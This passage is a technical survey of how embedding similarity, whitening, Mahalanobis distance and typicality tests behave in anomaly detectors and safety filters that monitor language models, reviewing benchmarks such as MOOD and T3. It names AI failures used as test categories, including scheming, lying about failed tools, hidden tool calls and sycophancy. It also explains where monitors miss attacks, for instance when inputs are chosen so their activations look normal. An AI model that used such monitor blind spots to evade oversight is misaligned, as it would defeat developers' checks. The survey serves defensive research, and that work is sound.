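Cosine can also be unreliable because rescaling a model's coordinates can change it without changing the model's predictions. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) demonstrates this with recommender systems, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, all predictions stay the same, but the films' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

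Under one common training penalty, all these versions are equally good, so the cosine between two films depends on which version training happens to produce. When there are as many dimensions as items, one version makes every item perpendicular to every other. A different penalty, which applies to the user and item vectors separately, fixes the scale of each coordinate and so makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues note that even these cosines may not be the best measure of similarity. They expect similar problems in deep networks, because training sets the scale of each dimension only indirectly.

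Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training, not from cosine. If training keeps all item vectors at length 1, the coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely, because rescaling would change the lengths. Normalizing the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. Many modern embedders normalize during training.

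Bouhsine's proof fails in some special cases. If the two films' vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. With many varied items, such a rescaling no longer keeps every length at 1, and the argument holds. Even then, how meaningful a unique cosine is depends on the training objective. Language models are trained to predict text, which doesn't require the activations for texts with similar meanings to have a high cosine.

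### What a change of coordinates preserves

A linear probe does not have this problem. Suppose we replace every activation x with x′ = Ax + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. The probe vector w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w then satisfies

w′·x′ = w·x + w′·c.

The last term is the same for every input, so a new threshold cancels it. Any two groups that a linear probe could separate before the change remain separable, and the best possible AUROC stays the same.

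Mahalanobis distance has the same property. The squared distance of x from the mean is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix. The change of coordinates turns x − μ into A(x − μ) and Σ into AΣAᵀ, and the factors of A cancel.

Rescaling one coordinate can change which stored example is closest to a query, by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Take a query (3, 3) and two stored examples, (2, 4) and (3, 1). The first example is closer by distance (1.41 against 2) and by cosine (0.95 against 0.89). Tripling the first coordinate gives a query of (9, 3) and examples of (6, 4) and (9, 1), and the second example is then closer by distance (2 against 3.16) and by cosine (0.98 against 0.96). A linear probe can keep the same scores if its first weight is divided by three. With w = (3, −1) before the change and (1, −1) after it, the probe scores the query 6 and the examples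 2 and 8 in both cases.

| Quantity | Subtracting the mean | Rotating the space | Rescaling coordinates unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | Same | Same | Same |
| Mahalanobis distance | Same | Same | Same |
| Effective dimension | Same | Same | Changes |
| Euclidean distance and its nearest neighbours | Same | Same | Changes |
| Cosine and its nearest neighbours | Changes | Same | Changes |
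| Rank-based similarity | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Rank-based similarity depends on the individual coordinates, so it can outperform cosine only when those coordinates are meaningful or a few of them are harmful, as in Parupudi's test.

The table describes what a probe could do with an ideal fit. The usual penalty on the length of w makes the probe rely more on features with large activations, so rescaling the activations before fitting may produce a different probe that fails differently on new data.

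The distinction matters for Wagh and Singh's results. They trained a small neural network on the raw Mamba states to recognize ungrammatical sentences, and it gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. They attribute this to the near-constant input. But a probe can cancel the mean with its threshold and use the deviations from it, even though an average cosine of 0.9999 means that a typical deviation is only 1% as long as the mean. The same kind of probe reached 79% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, where constant guessing would score about 50%, so the states differ in useful ways. They may contain little information about grammar, or their small variation may have made the probe hard to train.

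### Centring

Centring subtracts the mean from every activation, so it removes anisotropy caused by a nonzero mean but not anisotropy caused by a few high-variance coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Centring improved the agreement in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates had very high variance.

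Centring can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose the mean is (10, 0) and two texts have the activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). Their cosine is 0.9998 before centring and −1 after it. If most texts deviate from the mean by about 0.1, the two are opposites. But if most texts deviate by 5, both are close to average, and their opposite directions may be noise.

The mean also depends on the texts used to compute it. If developers centre representations using the mean of English text and the monitor then receives Turkish text whose mean differs by a vector δ, unrelated Turkish texts will have an average cosine of about |δ|²/(|δ|² + T), so a similarity filter could treat them all as alike.

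### Whitening

Whitening also rescales the centred activations along their principal components so that every direction has a variance of 1. Euclidean distance between whitened activations then equals Mahalanobis distance in the original space, and the typical cosine between unrelated activations returns to 1/√d.

Whitening gives every direction equal influence, whether it carries meaning or noise. Suppose that 50 of 4,096 directions carry the meaning of a text, each with a variance of 1, and the other 4,046 contain only noise, each with a variance of 0.0001. Two paraphrases have identical values in the first 50 directions and unrelated values in the rest. Before whitening, their cosine is about 50/50.4, or 0.99, while the cosine between unrelated texts is typically about 0.14 in magnitude. After whitening, the paraphrases' cosine is about 50/4,096, or 0.012, which is smaller than the typical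 magnitude of 0.016 for unrelated texts. The filter can no longer find the match, although a linear probe could still read all 50 directions.

Whitening can also fail to expose a weak feature. If one of the low-variance directions indicated harmful intent, whitening would increase its share of the squared length more than a hundredfold, but only to 1/4,096, so it would still barely affect a similarity measure. Reading the feature requires a probe that gives that direction most of the weight, and finding such a probe requires labelled examples or some other knowledge of the direction.

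Two milder corrections avoid some of this damage. The first, standardization, centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation, without rotating to principal components. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, it improved agreement with human ratings everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. The second removes the few principal components with the highest variance, and the right number depends on the model. For Parupudi's nine encoders with concentrated variance, removing ten components raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over it, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. In the ten other encoders, removing the top ten components lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, because those components carried useful information.

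Whitening fails completely when developers estimate the covariance from too few examples. If n activations are linearly independent, which requires n to be at most d, whitening them within the space they span makes them all equidistant. Every pair then has a cosine of exactly −1/(n − 1), whether the texts are near-copies or unrelated.

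## Anomaly detection without a known direction

Without labelled examples of an attack, a developer can't fit a probe vector for it. The usual fallback is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the ordinary distance from the mean after whitening. It responds to a shift in any direction, but only weakly, because harmless variation in all d directions adds to the score.

### The price of not knowing where to look

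Suppose whitened normal activations are 4,096-dimensional standard Gaussian vectors. Their squared length has mean 4,096. It is the sum of 4,096 independent terms, each with variance 2, so its standard deviation is √8,192, or about 90. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold on squared length must be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at about 4,307.

If an attack adds a fixed vector of length s to the activation, the average squared length rises by s². The detector therefore catches half of the attacks when s² is about 211, or s = 14.5. A unit-length probe in the same direction as the added vector gives scores with a standard deviation of 1, so it catches half of the attacks at s = 2.33.

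The detector is much weaker because a typical activation is nearly perpendicular to the added vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding a vector of length 14.5 to a perpendicular one of length 64 gives a length of only 65.6. At s = 2.33, the detector catches 1.2% of attacks, barely above its false positive rate. In the earlier example where the class means were 3.29 apart, the probe had an AUROC of 0.99, while squared length would have 0.53.

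In d dimensions, the detector catches half of the attacks when s = √(2.33 × √(2d)), which grows as the fourth root of d. This value is about 5 at d = 50 and 17 at d = 8,192. The probe catches half of the attacks at s = 2.33 in any number of dimensions.

In return, if the Gaussian premise holds, the detector catches 99% of attacks that shift activations by 21 or more in any direction. The probe catches 99% at a shift of 4.65 along its own direction, but only 1% when the shift is perpendicular to that direction, however large the shift.

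### Other tests

For a shift in a uniformly random direction, the best test at a given false positive rate raises an alarm when the activation x is long. The probability density of x under such a shift of length s, divided by its density without one, is a constant times the average of exp(s x·u) over all unit vectors u. This ratio depends only on the length of x and increases with it, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best test raises an alarm when the ratio is high. Any other test with a false positive rate of 1% must therefore miss at least about half of the shifts of length 14.5 in some direction.

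Statisticians call the smallest shift that a test can reliably detect in the worst direction the minimax separation. Yuri Ingster's papers of 1993 were a landmark in finding how it grows. Baraud (2002), in *Non-asymptotic minimax rates of testing in signal detection*, gives a bound for any fixed d. For every test with false positive rate α, there is a shift of length

(2d ln(1 + 4(1 − α − β)²))^(1/4)

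that the test misses with probability at least β. With α = 0.01, β = 0.5 and d = 4,096, this length is 8.6. The bound is looser than the 14.5 from the symmetry argument, but it also grows as the fourth root of d.

Partial knowledge of the direction helps a lot. Baraud also considers shifts that affect only k of the d coordinates, when the affected coordinates are unknown. If k is well below √d, the detectable squared shift is on the order of k log d. When only one of 4,096 coordinates shifts, a test on the largest coordinate catches half of the shifts of 4.7 standard deviations. There can be more candidate directions than dimensions. By the union bound, a developer can check a million given directions with a total false positive rate of at most 1% by setting each threshold at 5.6 standard deviations. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could supply such a list, though it helps only if one of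 its entries lies close to the attack's direction. Real scores may have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which would require higher thresholds.

Pooling inputs also makes a shift easier to detect. The average of n independent activations, multiplied by √n, is again a standard Gaussian vector, but a shift shared by all of them becomes √n times as long. With 39 inputs, a shift of 2.33 grows to 14.5. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that this method needs on the order of √d/s² samples and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia show in *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (2022) that the same number is enough when the shifted data have an unknown covariance. A monitor could pool separate conversations from one account, but neighbouring tokens in a single text are far from independent.

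### Fitting the covariance

The calculation so far assumes that the developer knows the covariance matrix Σ exactly. In practice, developers estimate it from n normal activations, and the estimate fits those activations better than it fits new ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write out the standard formulas, from which the size of the gap follows. If Σ̂ is the covariance of the training activations, their average squared Mahalanobis distance is the trace of Σ̂⁻¹Σ̂, which is exactly d for any data. For new Gaussian activations, the average is about

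d × n/(n − d − 2).

Suppose a developer estimates the mean and covariance from n = 10,000 training activations with d = 4,096 dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance then averages about 4,096 for those activations and about 6,940 for new harmless ones, 1.7 times as much. If the developer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances, about 4,260, practically every new harmless input sets off the alarm.

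The excess comes from directions in which the training data happened to vary little. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.13 to 2.7. In the direction with the lowest estimated variance, the detector multiplies a new input's squared deviation by almost eight.

| Training activations (d = 4,096) | Average squared distance of new inputs, relative to training inputs | Shift caught half of the time at 1% false positives |
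|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 16.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.04 | 14.7 |
| Covariance known exactly | 1 | 14.5 |

The last column applies when the developer sets the threshold on separate normal data. Doing so restores the false positive rate but not the lost sensitivity.

Shrinkage recovers some of that sensitivity by mixing the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, such as the identity matrix times the average variance. An equal mix would narrow the range of estimated variances in the example from 0.13–2.7 to about 0.56–1.85. A developer can instead keep only the highest-variance principal components, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate.

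Both remedies can discard the most useful directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi studied an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose last hidden layer has 512 dimensions, and tried to detect images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The nine components with the highest variance gave an AUROC of 0.881, while the other 503 gave 0.941, slightly more than all 512 together (0.939). However, a classifier using only the first nine components recognized the ten CIFAR-10 classes with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for one using only the rest. The SVHN images therefore differed most in directions that the network hardly used for classification. CIFAR-10 has about 100 training images per dimension of that layer, which is enough to estimate even the small variances well, but two or three per dimension would be too few.

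Choosing dimensions by relevance instead of variance can work better. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained an image classifier to base each class on a small subset of its features, then scored images by their distance to the nearest training examples. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal CIFAR-100 images, the share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 47.2% to 31.3%. Too small a subset lost information that separates normal from unfamiliar images. The method changes how the network is trained, so a developer cannot simply add it to an existing language model.

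### High density does not mean typical

Nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from the mean, but the Mahalanobis detector scores points near the mean as the most normal. At d = 4,096, the density at the mean is about e²⁰⁴⁸ times the density at a typical sample, yet an input that lands there is highly unusual, and a detector that flags only large distances misses it.

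Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this explanation for a failure they observed in Glow. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that learns an invertible map from data to standard Gaussian noise and can therefore compute a density for any input. After training on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, Glow assigned higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN than to its training images. Yet it never generated anything that looked like a house number. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it also never generated.

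They therefore test whether inputs belong to the typical set, where the negative log-density is close to its average for the distribution. For a standard Gaussian, one input x passes if

½ | |x|² − d | ≤ ε,

so the test flags both unusually long and unusually short vectors. It can also average the log-density over a batch of inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues set ε with validation data that the model had not seen, because the model may fit its training data too closely, as the estimated covariance does. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection*, build the same idea into a detector that accepts only points between two concentric spheres. Guarding both sides costs little. At d = 4,096, with the 1% of false alarms split equally between them, the outward shift that the detector catches half of the time rises from 14.5 to 15.3.

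An input can be typical in this sense and still be highly unusual. If an activation lies 64 standard deviations from the mean along one axis and exactly at the mean along the other 4,095, its squared length is 4,096, exactly the expected value, so it passes the test. A probe along that axis would give it a score of 64. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that the test cannot detect a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's own.

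Researchers also disagree about whether typicality explains Glow's failure. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes a rival explanation, that the models estimate the density badly. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) says that the typicality test does not carry over directly to general distributions, because it is hard to define typical sets for them that concentrate as the Gaussian one does.

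### Density depends on the coordinates

Better density estimates would not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's verdict should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions of the input it receives. Density violates this principle. If an invertible function f replaces x with f(x), the new density is

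p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

Suppose x is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so every value has density 1. Recording x² or √x instead keeps the same information but changes the densities. With x², the density is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9, so a density detector treats 0.9 as more anomalous. With √x, the densities are 0.63 and 1.90, so the detector treats 0.1 as more anomalous.

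Under weak conditions, an invertible map can turn any continuous distribution, in any number of dimensions, into a uniform one on a cube. The map replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier coordinates. Every point then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to choose a map that gives each point any desired density, so a map can even reverse the original ranking of points by density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) demonstrates such failures with two-dimensional data, so these failures don't require high dimension.

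A linear change of coordinates does not change how density ranks inputs, because the Jacobian determinant |det J| is the same everywhere. But a network's layers are nonlinear, so the densities before and after a layer could rank inputs differently even if the layer preserved all the information in the previous one. Choosing a layer therefore means making an assumption about what counts as unusual.

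Unlike a single density, the ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If p₁ is the density of harmful inputs and p₀ the density of harmless ones, a change of coordinates divides both by the same |det J(x)|, which cancels in p₁/p₀. But computing this ratio requires knowledge of harmful inputs, which an anomaly detector is supposed to work without. Le Lan and Dinh likewise conclude that developers need to state their prior assumptions about anomalies explicitly.

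The coordinate problem arises for continuous inputs such as images or activations. Text consists of discrete tokens, and relabeling them does not change their probabilities. A detector based on the probability of the text itself therefore avoids the problem, although repetitive text can still be more probable than any typical text.

### Flow models and autoencoders

Several studies from 2026 try to correct for concentration of length. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) maps inputs to Gaussian noise and includes a score that penalizes squared lengths above or below d. *The Signal in the Noise* tests more broadly whether the mapped input looks like typical Gaussian noise. A test that compares the distribution of the coordinates with a bell curve would catch the activation with one coordinate of 64 and 4,095 zeros. However, the lower bound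 for random directions still applies, so although such a test becomes more sensitive to some shifts, such as a small equal change in every coordinate, it must become less sensitive to others.

Variational autoencoders compress inputs into fewer coordinates, called latent coordinates, and training pushes the distribution of these coordinates towards a standard Gaussian. In high dimensions, most vectors drawn from that Gaussian lie near a sphere. Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*, argue that this makes anomalies hard to find, because an anomaly score that depends smoothly on the latent vector also concentrates around one value. They changed the training objective so that normal data gather in one small region of the sphere, then scored inputs by their average distance to the three nearest training examples. This detected unusual Mars landscapes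 and odd galaxies better than existing methods. A narrow range of normal scores makes outliers easier to see, but an anomaly may hardly change the score. Gathering the normal data in one place makes an anomaly's distance from them matter more.

The failure is much rarer with fewer dimensions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow's density when used to distinguish SVHN from CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each. They tested a flow on 47 data tables, most with fewer than 100 columns, and its mean AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. They attribute the difference to the number of dimensions and to the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels.

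Kim and colleagues also used a different type of flow. Its volume term |det J| is the same for every input, so it ranks inputs only by their distance from the centre of the Gaussian. Glow's volume term varies between inputs and can change the ranking.

Kim and colleagues also tested embeddings, which are closer to what an activation monitor receives. On four sets of text embeddings, the flow's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. Kim and colleagues count a result as a failure of the density method only if most other detectors do clearly better, which did not happen here. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.50 is useless for that task, so the rarity of failures by this definition is not evidence that anomaly detection works on embeddings.

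### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on language models. Existing guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, have been trained on so many kinds of harm that researchers can hardly find a new one to test them on. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure. They then measured recall on those seven, with a threshold that flagged 1% of 2,160 separate safe conversations.

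Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with two anomaly detectors. The first measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-token activation from its activations on safe training conversations. The second measures perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model fine-tuned on those safe conversations. The monitor adds the weighted anomaly score to the guard model's score. To choose the weight without using the seven failures, they took the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation.

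| Recall with Gemma 2 9B at 1% false positives | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
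| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but this average includes the familiar conversations. On the seven held-out failures alone, recall is lower and the gain is slightly larger, about eight percentage points. Nearly half of that gain comes from jailbreaks, and recall stays below 3% on three of the seven failures. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.5%, the combinations gained only 1.2 to 2.3 points over the guard model in the eight-set average.

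The Mahalanobis detector's gain depended on which activations it used. It raised the average by six points with the guard model's last token, but by only 0.5 to 1.8 points with averaged or maximum activations, or with the original model before guard training. Feng and colleagues report this comparison on the same test sets, so picking the best variant may have inflated the gain. The best variant also relies partly on a known direction, because guard training uses labelled harm and arranged the activations of familiar conversations mostly along one line from safe to unsafe.

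Feng and colleagues also compare adding anomaly detectors with using a larger guard model. A 1.5-billion-parameter monitor based on Qwen2.5 with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them reached 36.0%. The small monitor did better on held-out failures but worse on familiar ones, at 84.2% compared with 88.6%. The result did not hold for the Gemma 2 models, where the smallest monitor with both detectors reached 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the largest guard model alone. Adding both detectors to that guard model raised its average by only 0.4 percentage points, possibly because its training settings were poorly suited to its size.

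More varied training data did not reliably replace anomaly detection. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained a separate guard model on each of the six and counted a conversation as caught if any of these models flagged it. With Gemma 2 9B, the jointly trained model caught 82% of the scheming conversations, while the separate models caught 58%. But the jointly trained model caught fewer jailbreaks than the separate models (61% compared with 69%) and only 2% of the insecure code conversations.

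### Is harm unusual?

Anomaly detection relies on the assumption that harmful inputs are unusual and harmless ones are not. MOOD tests whether unusual but harmless inputs get flagged, using 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, the monitor flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%, although both thresholds allowed only 1% false positives on familiar safe conversations. If similarly unusual inputs made up 1% of harmless traffic, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance would raise roughly twice as many false alarms.

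Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data reduced the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check for benign anomalies and add them to the training data. This works for anomalies that recur, but developers have to notice each one first, and users always bring new topics and formats. If reviewers mistake an undiscovered attack for harmless traffic and add it to the normal data, the detector also learns to accept that attack.

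The opposite error, missing harm that looks ordinary, is harder to fix. In MOOD's tests of lying about tools, the assistant might tell a user that a playlist now exists after the tool returned an error. Most of the conversation is the same as if the tool had worked, so averaging perplexity over all tokens dilutes the few surprising ones. Insecure code, similarly, looks much like other code. The Mahalanobis detector can miss such cases because a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training data, as Feng and colleagues point out.

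A feature can also be easy for a probe to detect without making an input unusual. Suppose deception shifts whitened activations by five standard deviations along one direction out of 4,096. At a false positive rate of 1%, a probe along that direction detects 99.6% of the deceptive inputs, while the undirected detector detects 2%. Low recall from an anomaly detector is therefore no evidence that the activations don't encode the feature.

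Attackers can also choose inputs whose activations look normal. Held-out normal data can bound the false-alarm rate but not the rate of missed attacks, because bounding missed attacks would require knowing the minimum distance that any attack shifts the activations, and normal data doesn't provide that.

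## Safety filters based on similarity

A similarity filter embeds a new prompt, finds the stored examples closest to it and compares the similarity with a threshold. The examples can be known attacks, harmless prompts or both. The method works only if the embedding places prompts close together when the policy treats them alike.

### From prompt to verdict

*Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual similarity filter, which stores embeddings of known unsafe prompts and blocks any prompt too similar to one of them. A filter can instead store embeddings of safe examples and block any prompt too far from all of them.

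Some filters compare a prompt with both safe and unsafe examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the safe training prompts and from the mean of the unsafe ones. If both distances exceed a threshold, the filter treats the prompt as a possible new attack and updates its classifier. The filter detected 95.5% of the jailbreaks in the test, but its training also used an auxiliary set of jailbreaks, so the result does not show how well distance works without any examples of attacks.

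A filter that compares prompts with stored harmful examples can avoid all errors only if every forbidden prompt has a higher cosine with its nearest example than any permitted prompt has with its own. Suppose that 90% of an embedding's squared length encodes the topic and 10% encodes the intent, and that the filter stores a request for help stealing a car. A harmless question about car theft has the same topic part and the opposite intent part, so its cosine with the stored request is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A harmful request on an unrelated topic shares only the intent part, so its cosine is 0.1. Any threshold low enough to block the harmful request also blocks the harmless question. A linear probe along the intent direction would separate the two, with scores of about −0.32 for the harmless question and 0.32 for the harmful request.

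### Same topic, different intent

Kim and colleagues tested 11 encoders on 250 pairs of prompts that share a topic or wording but differ in safety. The average cosine between random prompts ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 across encoders, so the team rescaled each encoder's cosines to make them comparable. On the new scale, 0 is the average for random prompts and 1 means identical embeddings.

The rescaled similarity was highest, averaging 0.64, for pairs of questions about history, such as why Hitler attacked Poland and why he was right to attack it. Pairs that differ in context, such as stealing a car in reality and in a video game, averaged 0.59. Pairs that share a word with two meanings averaged 0.42, and pairs with figurative language averaged 0.36. The encoders therefore distinguished meanings fairly well, but purposes less well.

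In a second test, GPT-4 wrote five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts by changing a few words. The closest version's rescaled similarity to the original averaged 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the encoder. The corresponding raw cosines are about 0.68 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.91 for ST5-Base.

Given these numbers, a filter with a threshold of 0.95 could catch near-copies of known attacks without flagging most of the safe variants. It is less likely to catch attacks with new wording. Kim and colleagues give the example of asking how to bully someone and asking for a sarcastic comment that will hurt someone's feelings, which have the same purpose but share hardly any words.

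### A filter built from safe prompts

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes T3, a filter that stores only safe prompts. Its reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. Three encoders embed each prompt, and T3 scales every embedding to length 1.

For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics based on nearest neighbours. It draws a ball around each reference prompt, reaching to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. *Precision* is 1 if the new prompt falls inside at least one of these balls and 0 otherwise, and *density* is proportional to the number of balls it falls inside. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. *Recall* is the share of reference prompts inside that ball, and *coverage* is 1 if the ball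 contains any reference prompts and 0 otherwise. T3 fits a density model or a one-class support vector machine to the 12 numbers that the three encoders give for each safe prompt, then uses it to compute the anomaly score for new prompts.

To motivate the method, Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones by their distance from the safe mean. The AUROC was 0.733 with Euclidean distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis figure could be too high if the covariance was estimated from the same 10,000 safe texts, because those texts would then tend to have smaller distances than new safe texts. For Gaussian data with 1,024 dimensions, the same number as these embeddings, this effect alone would separate the 10,000 fitted texts from new safe texts with an AUROC of about 0.96.

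The benchmark tests avoid this problem by using held-out safe prompts. The table gives AUROCs for the better T3 variant, the best existing safety classifier in the comparison, and CIDER, an older method adapted to score a prompt by its distance from the five nearest safe examples.

| Source of harmful prompts | T3 | Best safety classifier | Distance to nearest safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.921 | 0.747 |
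| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.739 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.891 | 0.296 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.837 | 0.597 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.889 | 0.480 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.278 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.842 | 0.335 |

T3 does very well on offensive posts and comments, but existing classifiers do better on three of the five sets of harmful requests. An AUROC of 0.296 on AdvBench means that its harmful requests were usually closer to the safe reference prompts than other safe prompts were, while the filter relies on harmful requests being farther away.

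Ganguly and colleagues also report large reductions in false alarms when the filter catches 95% of harmful prompts. On the hate speech set Davidson, they compare T3's 3.5% with 61.7% for the best baseline, but their own results include 10.7% for Google's Perspective API. On OR-Bench, which tests whether a filter blocks harmless prompts that look harmful, T3's rates were 22.2% and 25.2%. Both are multiples of 1/600, and the test had 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones. The rates are therefore probably the share of toxic prompts that passed when the filter accepted 95% of safe ones, rather than the share of safe prompts it blocked.

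### Prompts from different sources

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts came from one collection and the safe prompts from others. OffensEval consists of social media posts, and even a friendly post differs from an instruction to an assistant. Without harmless posts in the test, a detector could get a high AUROC by recognizing social media posts rather than offensive language.

Differences between prompt datasets are easy to detect. Fomin identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy using sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests how well probes trained without a given dataset distinguish its malicious prompts from a shared pool of harmless ones. With Llama, the AUROC was 0.983 for AdvBench and 0.809 for HarmBench, close to T3's 0.968 and 0.810. Since two very different methods agree, AdvBench is probably easy to tell apart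 from ordinary prompts. Appending a question about the user's intent before reading the activation raised the HarmBench AUROC to 0.911, so the original probe had missed some of the available information.

T3's results across languages have the same weakness. Its AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 for toxic prompts in 14 languages, but the safe prompts came from a separate collection of conversations. Language alone does not explain these scores, because English scored as high as the other languages. The scores also do not show that T3 would accept harmless prompts in an unfamiliar language. The Mahalanobis detector in the MOOD benchmark nearly always flagged such prompts.

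T3 failed when both classes came from one source. On HH-RLHF, a dataset that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, no method in the comparison did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because many of the preferred responses contain toxic language and the two responses often have a cosine similarity above 0.95. Yet their appendix lists the same dataset among the sources of T3's safe reference set. T3 detected HILL, a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. A harder test would compare HILL prompts with questions from real students.

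### Scores that depend on other prompts

T3's recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are under test. For example, suppose k = 1, three reference prompts lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and a new prompt lies at 1.5. If the only other prompt under test is at 1.6, the ball around the new prompt has a radius of 0.1 and contains no reference prompts, so recall and coverage are both 0. If the other prompt is at 4 instead, the radius is 2.5 and the ball contains all three reference prompts, so both are 1.

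This helps T3 on benchmarks because harmful prompts from one collection tend to resemble one another, so the balls around them are small and contain few safe examples. A single attack among ordinary traffic has no similar prompts near it. Suppose the other n − 1 prompts under test are safe and come from the same distribution as the reference set. A reference prompt is then as likely as any of those n − 1 prompts to be among the k closest to the attack, so the expected recall is k/n, the same value Ganguly and colleagues derive for a safe prompt. The same argument applies to the whole distribution of recall and coverage, so neither statistic alone can distinguish a lone attack from a safe prompt, however far away the attack is.

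Precision and density do not depend on the other prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues used only these two measures, the reported error rate rose from 0.1% to 22.5% on OffensEval and from 1.1% to 34.9% on XSafety, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. For isolated attacks, an operator should probably expect error rates closer to the higher figures.

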